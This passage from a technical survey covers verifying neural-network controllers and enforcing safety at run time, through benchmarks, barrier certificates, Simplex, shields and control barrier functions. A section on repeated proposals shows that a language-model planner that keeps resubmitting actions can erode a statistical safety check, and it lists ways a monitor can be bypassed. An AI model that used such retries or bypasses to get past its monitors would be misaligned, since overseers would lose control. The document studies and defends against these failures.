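| Spacecraft docking | open | – | – | open |
| Pole balanced on a cart | proved for a smaller starting set, 227 s | open | – | – |

The 12 benchmarks contain 23 cases. Tools proved 14 of them as stated and refuted another seven, including an aircraft controller that three tools showed leaving its permitted range. To refute a case, a tool typically simulates a run that violates the requirement, then computes rigorous bounds on that run, because rounding errors could make an ordinary simulation misleading.

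The disagreement over the single pendulum comes from timing. In the benchmark, the network issues a command every 0.05 seconds and holds it until the next, but immrax can only analyse a network that updates continuously. Under continuous updates, the pendulum misses its target range. Like the robot's 1.5-second cycle, the pendulum shows that a proof for one update rate gives little assurance at another.

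Two cases remain open. The cart controller must settle the pole within 8 seconds and hold it there until 10 seconds have passed. It updates every 0.02 seconds, so the enclosure must stay tight enough through 500 updates. CORA succeeded only after shrinking each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its width, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume. In the docking case, a spacecraft must keep its speed below a limit that rises with its distance from the target. The permitted starts include one with a speed of 0.396 metres per second and a limit of 0.403. This thin margin probably makes the proof harder, because even a slight enlargement of the set crosses the limit. JuliaReach proved the property with the range of starting velocities halved.

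Results labeled "open" can differ greatly in how much the tool proved. JuliaReach could not verify the full quadrotor benchmark, but it did verify a starting set one hundredth as wide in each of six dimensions, which is a trillionth of the volume. CROWN-Reach verified the full set by splitting it into 1,024 pieces, while CORA took about a hundredth of CROWN-Reach's time.

The navigation results suggest that robust training can help more than a better verifier. The robustly trained controller learned from whole sets of states instead of individual points, and CORA verified it about 180 times faster than it verified the standard controller.

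Progress from year to year has been modest. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) tested five tools on the same 12 benchmarks, and the four tools that returned in 2026 settled essentially the same cases. Some ran faster. JuliaReach, for example, cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark networks are fairly simple, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. None of the networks takes camera images as input.

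### Two benchmarks up close

In the cruise-control benchmark, a car follows another that suddenly starts braking. Each car has a position, a speed *v* and an acceleration *a*. The acceleration responds to the commanded value *c* with a short lag and some air drag:

rate of change of *a* = −2*a* + 2*c* − 0.0001*v*².

The leader starts 79 to 100 metres ahead at about 32 metres per second and commands an acceleration of −2 metres per second squared. The follower starts at about 30 metres per second. The follower's network has five layers of 20 neurons and receives the set speed, the desired time gap, the follower's speed, the distance to the leader and the relative speed. It outputs an acceleration command every 0.1 seconds. Throughout the 5 seconds, or 50 commands, the gap must be at least 10 + 1.4 × the follower's speed, which is 52 metres at 30 metres per second.

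All four tools proved this property, but a follower that ignored the leader and held its speed at 30.2 metres per second would also satisfy it, with a gap of about 67 metres after 5 seconds. It would break the rule about 1.6 seconds later and hit the leader about 10 seconds after the braking began. The proof is sound, but its 5-second horizon is too short to show that the network reacts to the leader at all.

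The vertical collision-avoidance benchmark uses a system related to ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend. The system has nine networks, one for each previous advisory, each with five hidden layers of 20 neurons. The inputs are the intruder's relative altitude, the aircraft's own climb rate and the number of seconds until the two aircraft lose horizontal separation. Once a second, the system issues the highest-scoring of nine advisories, which range from "clear of conflict" to "strengthen climb to at least 2,500 feet per minute". After most new advisories, the pilot accelerates vertically at between a quarter and a third of gravitational acceleration (*g*).

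At the start, the intruder is 129 to 133 feet below the aircraft and 25 seconds away, and the aircraft is descending towards it at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second. The two must be more than 100 feet apart vertically at each of the next ten seconds. The specification covers every acceleration the pilot might choose, but the tools checked two simpler cases, in which the pilot always picks the middle acceleration or always picks the worst one. If the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, the separation requirement holds for the two slower descents and fails for the two faster ones. If the pilot always picks the worst, it holds only for the slowest descent.

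Some of these failures would occur whatever advisory the networks gave. Suppose the aircraft starts 129 feet above the intruder, descends at 25.5 feet per second and immediately pulls up as hard as the model allows, at *g*/3 or 10.7 feet per second squared. After two seconds the separation is 129 − 2 × 25.5 + 2 × 10.7, or about 99.5 feet, which is still a violation. The analysis stops 15 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, so a proof for these ten seconds doesn't rule out a collision later in the encounter.

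### Proofs without a time limit

A longer horizon would fix both benchmarks in principle, but enclosures grow with every step. Induction avoids this problem in the robot example. If the robot's distance *p* from the wall is zero or more, its distance one second later is *p*²/(*p* + 10), which is also zero or more. The same argument applies to every later second, so the robot never hits the wall. Splitting with simple ranges could never prove this, because the robot keeps getting closer to the wall and any enclosure of fixed fineness eventually crosses it.

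A *barrier certificate* generalises this argument. It is a function *B* of the state that meets three conditions:

- *B* is zero or negative at every permitted start.
- *B* is positive at every unsafe state.
- No step of the system leads from a state where *B* is zero or negative to one where it is positive.

For the robot, *B* = −*p* works. A *Lyapunov function* proves that a system settles down. It is positive everywhere except at the target, where it is zero, and it falls at every step. The robot's distance *p* is itself a Lyapunov function, because each cycle multiplies it by *p*/(*p* + 10), which is less than 1. (Engineers also use barrier functions to filter commands during operation, which is a separate technique.)

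For most systems, nobody can guess a suitable function, so researchers train a second network to represent it. A verifier searches for counterexamples, and researchers use them to correct the network until none remain, as with the verified value functions described earlier. Fossil, published by Alessandro Abate and colleagues in 2021, is a tool that automates this search. The training doesn't need to be trustworthy because the guarantee comes entirely from the verifier's final check.

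That check is the bottleneck. When motion is continuous, the third condition concerns the rate at which *B* changes, ∇*B* · *f*(*x*, *u*(*x*)), where *f* gives the motion and *u* is the controller. This rate is the product of one network's gradient and an expression containing another network's output, but most network verifiers accept only linear constraints. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) reviewed work on continuous-time systems with neural controllers and found that researchers had either skipped the verification or verified only linear controllers with a single layer.

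### Borrowing a proof from control theory

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer avoid learning a certificate by reusing one that control theorists have already proved. Their method, VerSAILLE, starts from a *control envelope*, a rule that says which actions are safe in each state without saying which to choose. The robot's envelope permits any speed from 0 to 10 for which *Tv* ≤ *p*, where *T* is the length of the control cycle. The method has four steps:

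1. **Prove the envelope safe.** The proof uses differential dynamic logic, which can express statements about programs that mix discrete decisions with differential equations. The statement has the form "start → [(control; motion)\*] safe", meaning that from any permitted start, the system is safe after any number of rounds. The proof depends on an invariant, a condition such as *p* ≥ 0 that every round preserves.
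2. **Extract a monitor.** A tool called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula that is true only when the envelope permits a given action in a given state.
3. **Check the network alone.** A network verifier proves that in every state satisfying the invariant, the network's action satisfies the monitor.
4. **Transfer the guarantee.** A theorem then establishes that the loop with the network in it is safe for unlimited time.

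The third step checks an open-loop property, so enclosure error does not accumulate. For a one-second cycle, this property includes the requirement *v* ≤ *p* from the beginning of this section. For a 1.5-second cycle, the envelope requires 1.5*v* ≤ *p*, which the robot's formula violates near the wall. The method derives the open-loop property to check, so engineers don't have to guess it.

The derived properties are rarely linear. For instance, stopping distance depends on the square of speed. A companion algorithm, Mosaic, replaces each curve with straight-line bounds, divides the problem into queries that an ordinary network verifier can handle, and checks any counterexamples against the exact formula. In the aircraft study, naive rewriting could have produced up to 39 trillion queries, while Mosaic produced about 19,000.

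That study covered a larger version of the vertical collision-avoidance system, with six hidden layers of 45 neurons in each network. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer considered intruders in level flight, altitude differences of up to 8,000 feet and encounters 6 to 40 seconds from the loss of horizontal separation. They ignored "clear of conflict" advisories and analysed the other eight networks. The two used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" advisories were safe, and each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six were unsafe. In one counterexample, the system tells the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more and then to descend, and the aircraft nearly collide 6 seconds later. When the intruder could also climb or descend, even the two safe networks had counterexamples.

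The algorithm lists all unsafe regions, up to 49,428 for a single network, and engineers can use the list to retrain the network or decide where a fallback should take over. It can also reveal problems that ordinary tests miss. In another study, a network steering an airship in gusty wind performed very well on average but was provably unsafe in large parts of its input space.

VerSAILLE's guarantees still depend on the envelope's model. Its cruise-control proof covers unlimited time but assumes that the car in front drives at constant speed. In the competition benchmark, the car in front brakes, but the proof covers only 5 seconds. Neither proof implies the other, and a real car needs a guarantee that covers unlimited time and holds even when the car in front brakes.

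### Allowing for imperfect sensors and arithmetic

These proofs treat measurements, commands and calculations as exact. At the wall, the robot's formula gives a speed of exactly zero, so an error of a millimetre per second in the wrong direction causes a collision. Braking earlier doesn't help, because small errors in later cycles can still push the robot into the wall.

Teuber, Lohar and Beckert extend VerSAILLE to cover errors up to a stated size. They describe the problem as a game in which the controller chooses an action and an opponent then chooses the errors. They first check that the envelope always contains an action that is safe against every error up to that size, and then that the network always outputs such an action.

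An envelope that only lets the robot move forwards fails the first check. Letting the robot reverse and lowering the first constant in the envelope's formula from 10 to 9.5 fixes this, because the robot then backs away from the wall at half a metre per second. In the worst combination of errors, which the proof covers, the robot is touching the wall, its sensor overstates the distance by 0.25 metres, and its actual speed is 0.25 metres per second higher than commanded. The formula gives 9.5 − 100/10.25, or −0.256. Adding the speed error leaves −0.006, so the robot still backs away at 6 millimetres per second.

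Because some error is permitted, the controller can use less precise arithmetic that runs faster. Small control chips often use fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point and therefore round more coarsely than floating-point numbers. The tool Daisy chooses the precision of each variable so that the total rounding error stays within the bound. For the robot, it reduced the numbers from 32 bits to at most 17 and the running time from 68 clock cycles to 30. The permitted error must also cover sensor and actuator errors, so rounding can use only part of it.

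The method also works for larger controllers. The published cruise-control envelope did not tolerate errors because it relied on the car braking at exactly its maximum rate, so Teuber, Lohar and Beckert had to revise it. Verifying the 256-neuron controller then took 9.3 minutes, compared with 2 minutes for exact arithmetic, and generating the code took about 90 minutes. They also verified the two safe aircraft networks with rounding errors included.

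### Cameras in the loop

All the controllers above take physical quantities such as distance and speed as input. When the input is an image, step 1 of reachability analysis requires the set of images that the camera could take from a given set of positions. The aircraft-taxiing studies obtain this set from a generative network.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) attributes the difficulty to input size. A taxiing controller needs only two numbers, the aircraft's sideways position and its heading error, but an image-based one receives 128 pixels. The generator takes those two numbers and two more that represent all other variation between images. The generator and controller together form a single network with four inputs, which ordinary verifiers can analyse. The starting set must still be split finely. According to *Stochastic World Models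 for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), the original study used 128 × 128 cells.

The result assumes that the four numbers can produce every image the camera might take, so the proof doesn't cover an oil stain or a shadow unlike any in the training images. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists simplifications that also separate the generator from the real camera. The researchers shrank the original colour images from 200 × 360 pixels, and then replaced the trained generator with a smaller network that imitates it. The 2024 study addresses a different weakness, which is that the verifier can lose information about how each command depends on the state. It prevents this by joining several rounds of the loop into one large network.

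Researchers have applied the same idea to a car that brakes for an obstacle, checking a 100 × 100 grid of starting cells against every image the generator can produce. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* describes this benchmark as still open. It also tests image models by running the perception network on images from each source and comparing its estimates with the true state. An image can look wrong to a person and still be adequate if it leads the controller to the same estimate as a real image would. Other images look right but lead to a different estimate, which is more dangerous.

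Rendering-based methods calculate the image from a three-dimensional model of the scene. For a set of camera positions, the verifier computes the range of values each pixel could take. With the car camera described earlier, the feet of a pedestrian 45 to 50 metres away appear 30 to 33 pixels below the horizon, so they can affect only those rows of the image. The link between position and image is calculated from explicit geometry rather than learned, but the method assumes that the scene model contains everything the camera could see, with the right lighting and materials. Rain on the lens, for example, invalidates the guarantee unless the model includes it.

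### Combining proofs with tests

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) divides a system into components and gives each one a contract, which states what the component guarantees and under what assumptions. The evidence for a contract can be a machine-checked proof, a set of simulations or an assumption such as a manufacturer's specification. The tool doesn't try to prove anything about images.

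Their main example is a car with automatic emergency braking that estimates the distance ahead from a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. The manufacturer guarantees the radar when the car in front is wide enough, and the laser when there is no rain or snow. The median of three numbers is always within the range of any two of them, so when both guarantees apply, the combined estimate is accurate whatever the camera's reading. Both apply in 35% of the simulated scenes, so those need no testing and all the simulations can go to the other 65%. If tests showed that the estimate was accurate in at least 99% of those, for example, the overall figure would be at least 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.99, or 99.35%.

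The tool combines contracts for different components by adding up their possible failure probabilities and multiplying their confidence levels. After 8 hours of simulation, it established that the car keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59%, at 99.8% confidence. Testing the system without the sensor guarantees gave 91.55%. In a second example, a drone flying along a wall in wind, the figures were 99.81% with the sensor guarantees and 99.61% without them, at 99.9% confidence.

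Combining the evidence improves the guarantee, but 94.59% still allows a failure in about one encounter in 18, which is unacceptable for a braking system. More simulation would raise the figure, though not above 99%, because the example assumes only that full braking works as specified at least 99% of the time. The proofs for the braking system took a long time to write by hand, whereas the AI coding tool Claude Code wrote the drone proofs in minutes. A separate proof checker catches errors in both sets of proofs, but not in the contracts themselves.

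The braking example replaces the camera with a simple model that outputs the true distance plus a little random noise. The model leaves out missed cars, bridges misidentified as cars, and larger errors in low sun. Vin and colleagues state that their results are sound for the simulated system and leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work.

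## Enforcing safety limits while the system runs

In VerSAILLE, a verifier proves in advance that the network's action satisfies a monitor formula in every permitted state. A running system can instead evaluate such a formula on each action the network proposes and block any that fail. Engineers then have to verify the check and whatever takes over when it blocks an action, but not the network itself.

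Control engineers call this approach run-time assurance and the checking component a safety filter. Its main attraction, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, is that the filter treats the learned component as a black box. The proof therefore gets no harder as the network grows, and engineers don't have to repeat it after retraining. The filter can also be much simpler than the component it checks, because it only has to keep the system safe, not make it perform well. Hobbs and colleagues still want some independent confidence in the learned component, because a filter enforces only the limits that someone has written down and the system can measure.

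### Simplex: a monitor, a switch and a fallback

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s so that engineers could safely upgrade control software on a running system. It combines an unproved primary controller, here the learned component, with a fallback controller, a monitor and a switch. In each control cycle:

1. The learned component proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the action would lead to by the next cycle.
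3. The monitor checks whether the fallback could still keep the system safe from that state.
4. If it could, the switch passes the proposed action. Otherwise, the fallback acts now.

Suppose a vehicle is 60 metres from an obstacle, travels at 20 metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared. It needs 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 metres to stop. The learned controller proposes to hold its speed, and the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds. It passes the proposal five times, which brings the vehicle to exactly 50 metres. A sixth pass would leave 48 metres, too few to stop in, so the fallback brakes fully. (A real design would add a buffer.)

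The proof is by induction. Every action the switch passes leads to a state from which the fallback works, and the fallback itself never leaves such states, so the argument holds whatever the network outputs. The proof relies on distinguishing a state that is safe now from one that can stay safe. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car moving at 100 miles per hour toward a wall two feet away has not crashed yet, but no controller can stop it in time.

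Engineers can compute the set of recoverable states in advance, for example with the reachability methods described earlier, or the monitor can simulate the fallback manoeuvre in each cycle. The simulation covers a limited time, so it must end in a state that the system can maintain indefinitely. A car can stop, a fixed-wing aircraft can fly in circles, and a spacecraft can enter a closed orbit around its target that requires no fuel.

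Simulation also allows the system to use a fallback that has not been proved safe. Once the monitor has checked a complete route to safety, the system can keep that route in reserve while the fallback searches for a better one. If the search fails, the system follows the last route that passed the monitor's check.

The switch also needs a rule for when to hand control back. If it does so as soon as the danger passes, the two controllers may alternate rapidly, which wears out actuators and jolts passengers. A "latched" switch keeps the fallback in control until a further condition is met, such as a collision-free course or a human reset.

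A system with several hazards needs several monitors, and their fallbacks can conflict. For example, an aircraft that climbs to avoid the ground may leave its permitted airspace. The system can deal with the most urgent threat first, as a human pilot would, and accept that the aircraft may breach a less important boundary. Alternatively, it can use a single fallback that accounts for all the hazards together. Hobbs and colleagues note that this second approach finds better manoeuvres but costs much more to develop.

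### Shields computed from temporal rules

A shield is a filter that a computer derives from a temporal rule. It suits systems that have a finite number of states or that engineers can reasonably model as finite.

Suppose a drone inspecting a mine must never run out of charge away from its dock. Moving one cell or hovering for one step uses one or two units of charge, depending on the air currents. The algorithm lists every state, meaning every combination of distance from the dock and remaining charge, and deletes those that break the rule. It then deletes every state in which every available action could lead to a deleted state, and repeats this until no more states can be deleted. In the remaining states, the shield permits only actions that cannot lead to a deleted state.

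In this example, the drone needs at least two units of charge for each cell of distance from the dock. Suppose it is three cells away with nine units. Moving outwards could leave it four cells away with seven units, one fewer than it needs, so the shield blocks that action. Hovering could leave it three cells away with seven units, which is enough, so the shield allows it.

The calculation is a game with the air currents modeled as the opponent, similar to the pursuit games described earlier, and it also requires a lot of computation as the number of variables grows. This kind of shield enforces only the "must never" part of a rule.

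Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues applied shields to reinforcement learning in 2018. A network that learns by trial and error will try dangerous actions, and a shield can block them during and after training. The usual alternative is to subtract points for unsafe behaviour. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the right penalty is hard to choose and does not guarantee safety in operation.

### Control barrier functions

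Simplex either passes an action or replaces it completely. A control barrier function lets the filter make the smallest correction that keeps the system safe. The function *h*(*x*) is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. The filter requires

d*h*/d*t* + γ*h* ≥ 0,

where γ, the decay rate, is a positive number. The condition lets *h* fall quickly when the system is far from the boundary and more slowly as it gets closer. Since *h* can't fall faster than an exponential decay, which never reaches zero, the system never leaves the safe set.

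If the state changes at a rate *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, where *u* is the control, the condition is linear in *u*. The filter can therefore find the closest safe action to the proposed one, *u*ₚ, by solving a quadratic program:

minimise ‖*u* − *u*ₚ‖², subject to ∇*h* · (*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*) + γ*h*(*x*) ≥ 0 and the limits of the actuators.

A program of this kind is small enough to solve in every control cycle. Each further safety limit adds another linear constraint.

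For the vehicle above, let *d* be the distance to the obstacle, *v* the speed, *b* the maximum braking and *a* the acceleration. A suitable barrier function is the distance left over after an emergency stop:

*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*) = 60 − 50 = 10.

The distance shrinks at a rate *v*, and the stopping distance changes at a rate *va*/*b*, so d*h*/d*t* = −*v* − *va*/*b* = −20 − 5*a*. With a decay rate of 1 per second, the condition becomes

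−20 − 5*a* + 10 ≥ 0, or *a* ≤ −2.

The learned controller proposes an acceleration of 0, and the filter changes it to −2 metres per second squared. If the controller keeps proposing 0, the braking increases to about 3.2 after one second and 3.6 after two, and approaches 4. Simplex would have waited half a second and then braked fully.

Engineers also have to show that there is always a permitted action that satisfies the condition. Here, full braking does, because *a* = −4 makes d*h*/d*t* zero. Distance alone would not work as a barrier function, because its rate of change is −*v*, which doesn't include the acceleration. The filter would have nothing to adjust until the vehicle was already moving dangerously fast.

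The decay rate determines how early the filter acts. At 0.5 per second, it would require braking of 3 metres per second squared immediately. At 2 per second, it would allow the proposed acceleration of 0 at first and brake harder later. *Safe-SDL* (2026), which proposes barrier filters for laboratories where AI plans the experiments and robots carry them out, stresses that the decay rate must match what the actuators can deliver.

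The filter can also allow for disturbances by requiring the condition to hold for the worst one in a stated range. If a downhill slope could reduce the vehicle's braking by up to 0.5 metres per second squared, the guaranteed braking falls to 3.5 and the margin *h* falls from 10 metres to 2.9. The filter then commands −3.5, which is close to an emergency stop, instead of a gentle −2.

### Evidence from aircraft

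The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which protects fighter aircraft from flying into the ground, is the best-documented filter in service. It continually simulates one recovery manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5*g* pull-up, and flies it if the simulated path comes too close to the terrain in its database. Auto GCAS is a latched Simplex design with a human pilot as the unproved controller.

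Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9*g*. His F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports that the system has saved 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, probably because the two counts date from different times. Both organisations helped develop the system. The individual saves are convincing, since an unconscious pilot in a steep dive is unlikely to survive otherwise. The laboratory also claims that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes, but this is harder to judge from saves alone because it also depends on how many crashes the system fails to prevent.

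This record shows that a simple filter can work for years with a controller that nobody can verify. It provides less evidence about learned controllers, which may fail more often than a trained pilot and in different ways. Unlike an unconscious pilot, a failing learned controller can also keep proposing new actions.

Learned controllers now fly aircraft too, with a person as the main safeguard. Harpley (2024) reported in *Air Force Secretary Flies in an AI-Piloted F-16* that Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the US Air Force, was aboard one such flight. Small Wars Journal's *The F-16 Flies With AI* (2026) describes six modified F-16s at Eglin Air Force Base that run autonomy software on top of unchanged core avionics. A pilot commands the take-off and can override the software. Such flights can produce a lot of data about the software, but a safe flight with an alert pilot aboard is weak evidence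 that an automatic filter works. Better evidence would be how often a filter intervened, how many of those interventions were necessary, and how many dangers it missed.

Hobbs and colleagues simulate a 50-kilogram spacecraft approaching another. It must stay at least 500 metres away, and its speed limit falls as it gets closer. The filter passes a command only if it can still find a route to a safe orbit afterwards. The simulation uses a deterministic model, so it doesn't test the filter against sensor noise or thruster faults.

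### Repeated proposals

The Simplex proof depends on the monitor classifying each action correctly, but many real checks are statistical and sometimes pass an unsafe action. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a check can become much weaker when the learned component can try again after a rejection. The paper is a draft preprint from September 2026, with proofs but no experiments.

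Suppose a warehouse robot reaches a junction with ten aisles, all blocked. Each aisle has its own sensor, which wrongly reports a blocked aisle as clear 5% of the time. The planner proposes the first aisle, then the second if the check rejects the first, and so on, and the robot enters the first aisle that passes. If the sensors' errors are independent, the chance that it enters a blocked aisle is

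1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40.

With 50 proposals, the chance is 0.92. The planner only has to keep submitting proposals, as language-model planners often do. It doesn't have to be adversarial or have any information about how the check works.

The increase depends on how the errors are related. Over ten tries, the chance stays at 5% if all the sensors fail together and reaches 50% if no two ever fail at the same time. A designer who doesn't know which case applies can limit the planner to ten proposals and test each at 0.5%, which keeps the total chance at or below 5% in every case. But this works only if something enforces the limit, and the stricter test will also reject more safe actions.

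Wan and colleagues instead propose certifying a whole set of actions at once. The check computes a set of permitted actions before evaluating any proposal, and it makes an error if that set contains any unsafe action. If the probability of such an error is 5%, the chance of executing an unsafe action from the set is at most 5%, however many proposals the planner makes. Wan and colleagues prove that no weaker requirement gives the same protection against every possible planner.

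The check builds the permitted set by finding every state consistent with the measurements and permitting only actions that are safe in all of them. For the vehicle above, suppose the perception contract limits any overstatement of the distance to 3 metres. A reading of 60 metres then means that the true distance is at least 57. At 57 metres, *h* is 7 and the barrier condition requires *a* ≤ −2.6. Any greater distance would permit gentler braking, so the permitted set runs from −2.6 to −4, and a planner can search it any number of times.

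Errors in the state estimate can compound in the same way. Suppose a drone has 13 state variables, and engineers give each one an interval that contains the true value 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, all 13 intervals are right only 51% of the time. The intervals have to cover the whole state jointly, and for the whole run. At ten decisions per second, an error probability of 1 in 100,000 per decision gives an upper bound of 36% on the probability of at least one error in an hour.

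Wan and colleagues bound the total risk over a run by

Γ + Σ ε + η.

Here Γ is the probability that the true state ever falls outside the estimated set. Each ε is the probability that the check miscalculates the permitted set at one step, and the sum runs over all steps. The last term, η, is the remaining risk that the fallback or the design-time proof fails. If the calculation is deterministic and correct, every ε is zero, and only Γ and η remain. The learned component does not appear in the bound, so engineers can retrain or replace it without repeating the safety argument.

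This independence rests on two main assumptions:

- **No bypass.** Every action must go through the check. If the learned component can reach the actuators by another route even occasionally, the bound no longer applies. A rule that skips the check when the network reports high confidence is also a bypass. The network may narrow the permitted set, but it must never widen it.
- **A valid fallback.** When the permitted set is empty or the proposal falls outside it, a separately certified fallback must be able to take over. Every permitted action must also leave the fallback usable in the next step.

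Simplex, barrier filters and shields are special cases of the wider theorem. The classical Simplex proof, for example, assumes one proposal per cycle, an exactly known state and a deterministic rule. Under those assumptions, only η remains. The retry calculation is elementary and doesn't depend on the rest of the preprint. The wider theorem does not determine how large the permitted set will be in practice. If the certified set is almost always empty, it is still sound, but the system almost always runs on its fallback.

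### What no check can do with poor information

The preprint's second theorem concerns a check that can't see the state clearly. Suppose a car approaches a bend on a road that is either wet or icy. Its present speed is safe on the wet road but not on the icy one. The check has to decide from sensor data whether to permit that speed. Three numbers describe its position:

- ᾱ is the largest acceptable probability that it permits something unsafe when the road is icy.
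- β is the largest acceptable probability that it refuses the present speed when the road is merely wet.
- δ measures how different the sensor data are in the two cases, from 0 (the same distribution) to 1 (no overlap). It is the largest difference that the change from wet to icy can make to the probability of any event in the data.

Wan and colleagues prove that

ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1.

On ice, the check permits the present speed with probability at most ᾱ. Its decision depends only on the data, so switching to the wet road can raise that probability by at most δ, to ᾱ + δ. But on the wet road the check must permit the speed with probability at least 1 − β, so 1 − β can't exceed ᾱ + δ.

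If δ is 0.3 and the designer accepts a 1% risk on ice, β must be at least 0.69, so the check will refuse a safe speed on at least 69% of wet roads. No algorithm using the same data can do better, even with a larger network or a more careful proof.

More data can help, but only if it distinguishes the two cases. For one standard model with Gaussian noise, Wan and colleagues derive an upper limit on δ that grows with the square root of the number of measurements, so doubling the limit requires four times as many measurements. If no sensor responds to the difference between water and ice, δ stays at zero however many measurements the car takes.

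Safe operation is still possible under the theorem. The operator can keep the car off the road in freezing weather, which rules out ice. The car can drive slowly enough to be safe on ice, so it doesn't have to identify the surface. Or it can hand over to its fallback and stop while there is still room. Each option reduces availability or speed. A designer who promises a useful and reliable check should be able to name the sensor that makes δ large.

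### How run-time enforcement fails

A filter with a correct proof can still act on a wrong state estimate. Suppose the vehicle's sensor reports that the obstacle is 60 metres away when it is 45 metres away. The filter calculates a margin of 10 metres and commands gentle braking, although the true margin is −5 metres. Even if the vehicle braked fully from that moment, it would hit the obstacle at 6.3 metres per second (23 km/h).

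A wrong estimate can also make the filter dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an F-16 whose navigation unit fails, so that Auto GCAS rolls the aircraft upside down and pulls it into the ground. To prevent this, monitors check that each component is still sending signals and that its readings are plausible, and the system does not start a recovery if a component it relies on has failed. This leaves the pilot unprotected, but the filter does no harm. A learned controller without a pilot would need another fallback that doesn't use the failed sensor.

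Sometimes the necessary information isn't available. The US Air Force has a version of the system that also prevents mid-air collisions, and its flight tests in 2017 were successful. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, the service could not field it because no suitable encrypted, high-speed data link existed to give each aircraft the others' positions.

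Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, argue against relying on a network's own estimate of its reliability, because a model can be wrong with high confidence in conditions its training did not cover. They describe a commercial system built around independent checks, so they have an interest in the argument. They also find that guidance and research in aviation, space and nuclear power increasingly call for such checks, although the sources they cite range from a presidential memorandum to a standard still in development.

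A filter can also have no safe action available. Suppose a van follows the vehicle so closely that braking harder than 1 metre per second squared would cause a rear-end collision, but avoiding the obstacle requires braking at 2 metres per second squared or more. No acceleration satisfies both constraints, so the quadratic program has no solution. Engineers have to decide in advance what the system does in that case, such as braking fully and accepting the less harmful collision. A better design keeps the vehicle out of such situations by including the gap behind it in the definition of the safe set.

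The fallback may also become unsafe as conditions change. Stopping is sensible on a quiet road but not on a railway crossing, so a proof that the vehicle can always stop does not establish that the place where it stops is safe.

Late switching causes failures even when the estimate and the fallback are good. The barrier condition assumes continuous control, but computers issue commands at intervals. With a decay rate of 2 per second, the filter above leaves an acceleration of 0 unchanged at 60 metres. If the vehicle holds that command for one second, it will be 40 metres from the obstacle but need 50 to stop, so it will hit the obstacle at 8.9 metres per second (32 km/h). A delay in the brakes has a similar effect. At 20 metres per second, the vehicle travels 10 metres in half a second, which is its entire margin. Engineers can handle both problems by subtracting from *h* the distance covered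 during the delay, or by checking the predicted state at the end of the cycle, as Simplex does.

Delays are longer in an automated laboratory, where a single command may start a process that lasts for minutes. *Safe-SDL* warns that the state can drift between when the planner issues a command and when the equipment completes it, which continuous-time proofs don't cover. It proposes that the system reserve the equipment, simulate the command, check the simulated result against the safety limits, execute the command under continuous monitoring and then confirm the final state. If any step fails, the system aborts and rolls back. This protocol borrows from databases, which can undo an incomplete transaction. A robot can often return to its starting position, but a chemical reaction is harder to reverse, so most of the protection has to come from the checks before execution.

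Finally, people may switch off a filter that interferes too often. While Auto GCAS was being developed, one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to disable it. False alarms easily outnumber real ones when the danger is rare. If a real threat arises once every 50,000 flight hours and the filter intervenes wrongly once every 1,000, pilots will experience 50 false recoveries for every real one.

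The developers therefore ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. To find out what pilots would regard as interference, researchers in a 1995 study had them fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and start a recovery when they felt they had to. From the results, the developers decided that an automatic recovery does not count as a nuisance if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, because an alert pilot would already have acted. Pilots can also select a mode with smaller buffers for low flying, or turn the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch increased pilots' trust.

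That solution depends on a manoeuvre that works at the last moment, and on a human who is usually competent. A lift can tolerate more false alarms, since reopening its doors causes little disruption. A filter around a poor learned controller may have to intervene constantly, and each intervention can disrupt the task or surprise people nearby. Dai and colleagues argue that catastrophic failures arise in rare, extreme conditions and from interactions, so designers should build safety in through worst-case design instead of filtering unsafe outputs afterwards. Engineers can do both by training the controller against the limits, so that it makes fewer unsafe proposals, and using the filter to block those that remain.

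## Handling components too large to verify

The networks in the closed-loop verification competition have at most a thousand neurons. Language models have billions of parameters, and so do many vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written or spoken instruction into robot movements. No verifier can analyse a whole network of that size, so an operator who wants a guarantee needs another method.

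### Four ways to avoid proving the whole network

One option is distillation, in which engineers train a small network to copy the large one on a single narrow task, then verify and deploy only the small one. The proof doesn't need to cover the large network, because it never runs in operation. Distillation suits tasks with a few physical inputs, such as choosing a braking force from distance and speed, but a robot that must follow arbitrary instructions would lose most of that ability if its network were small enough to verify. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest going further and replacing the network with ordinary code, which an AI system writes or which researchers extract by studying the network's internal workings.

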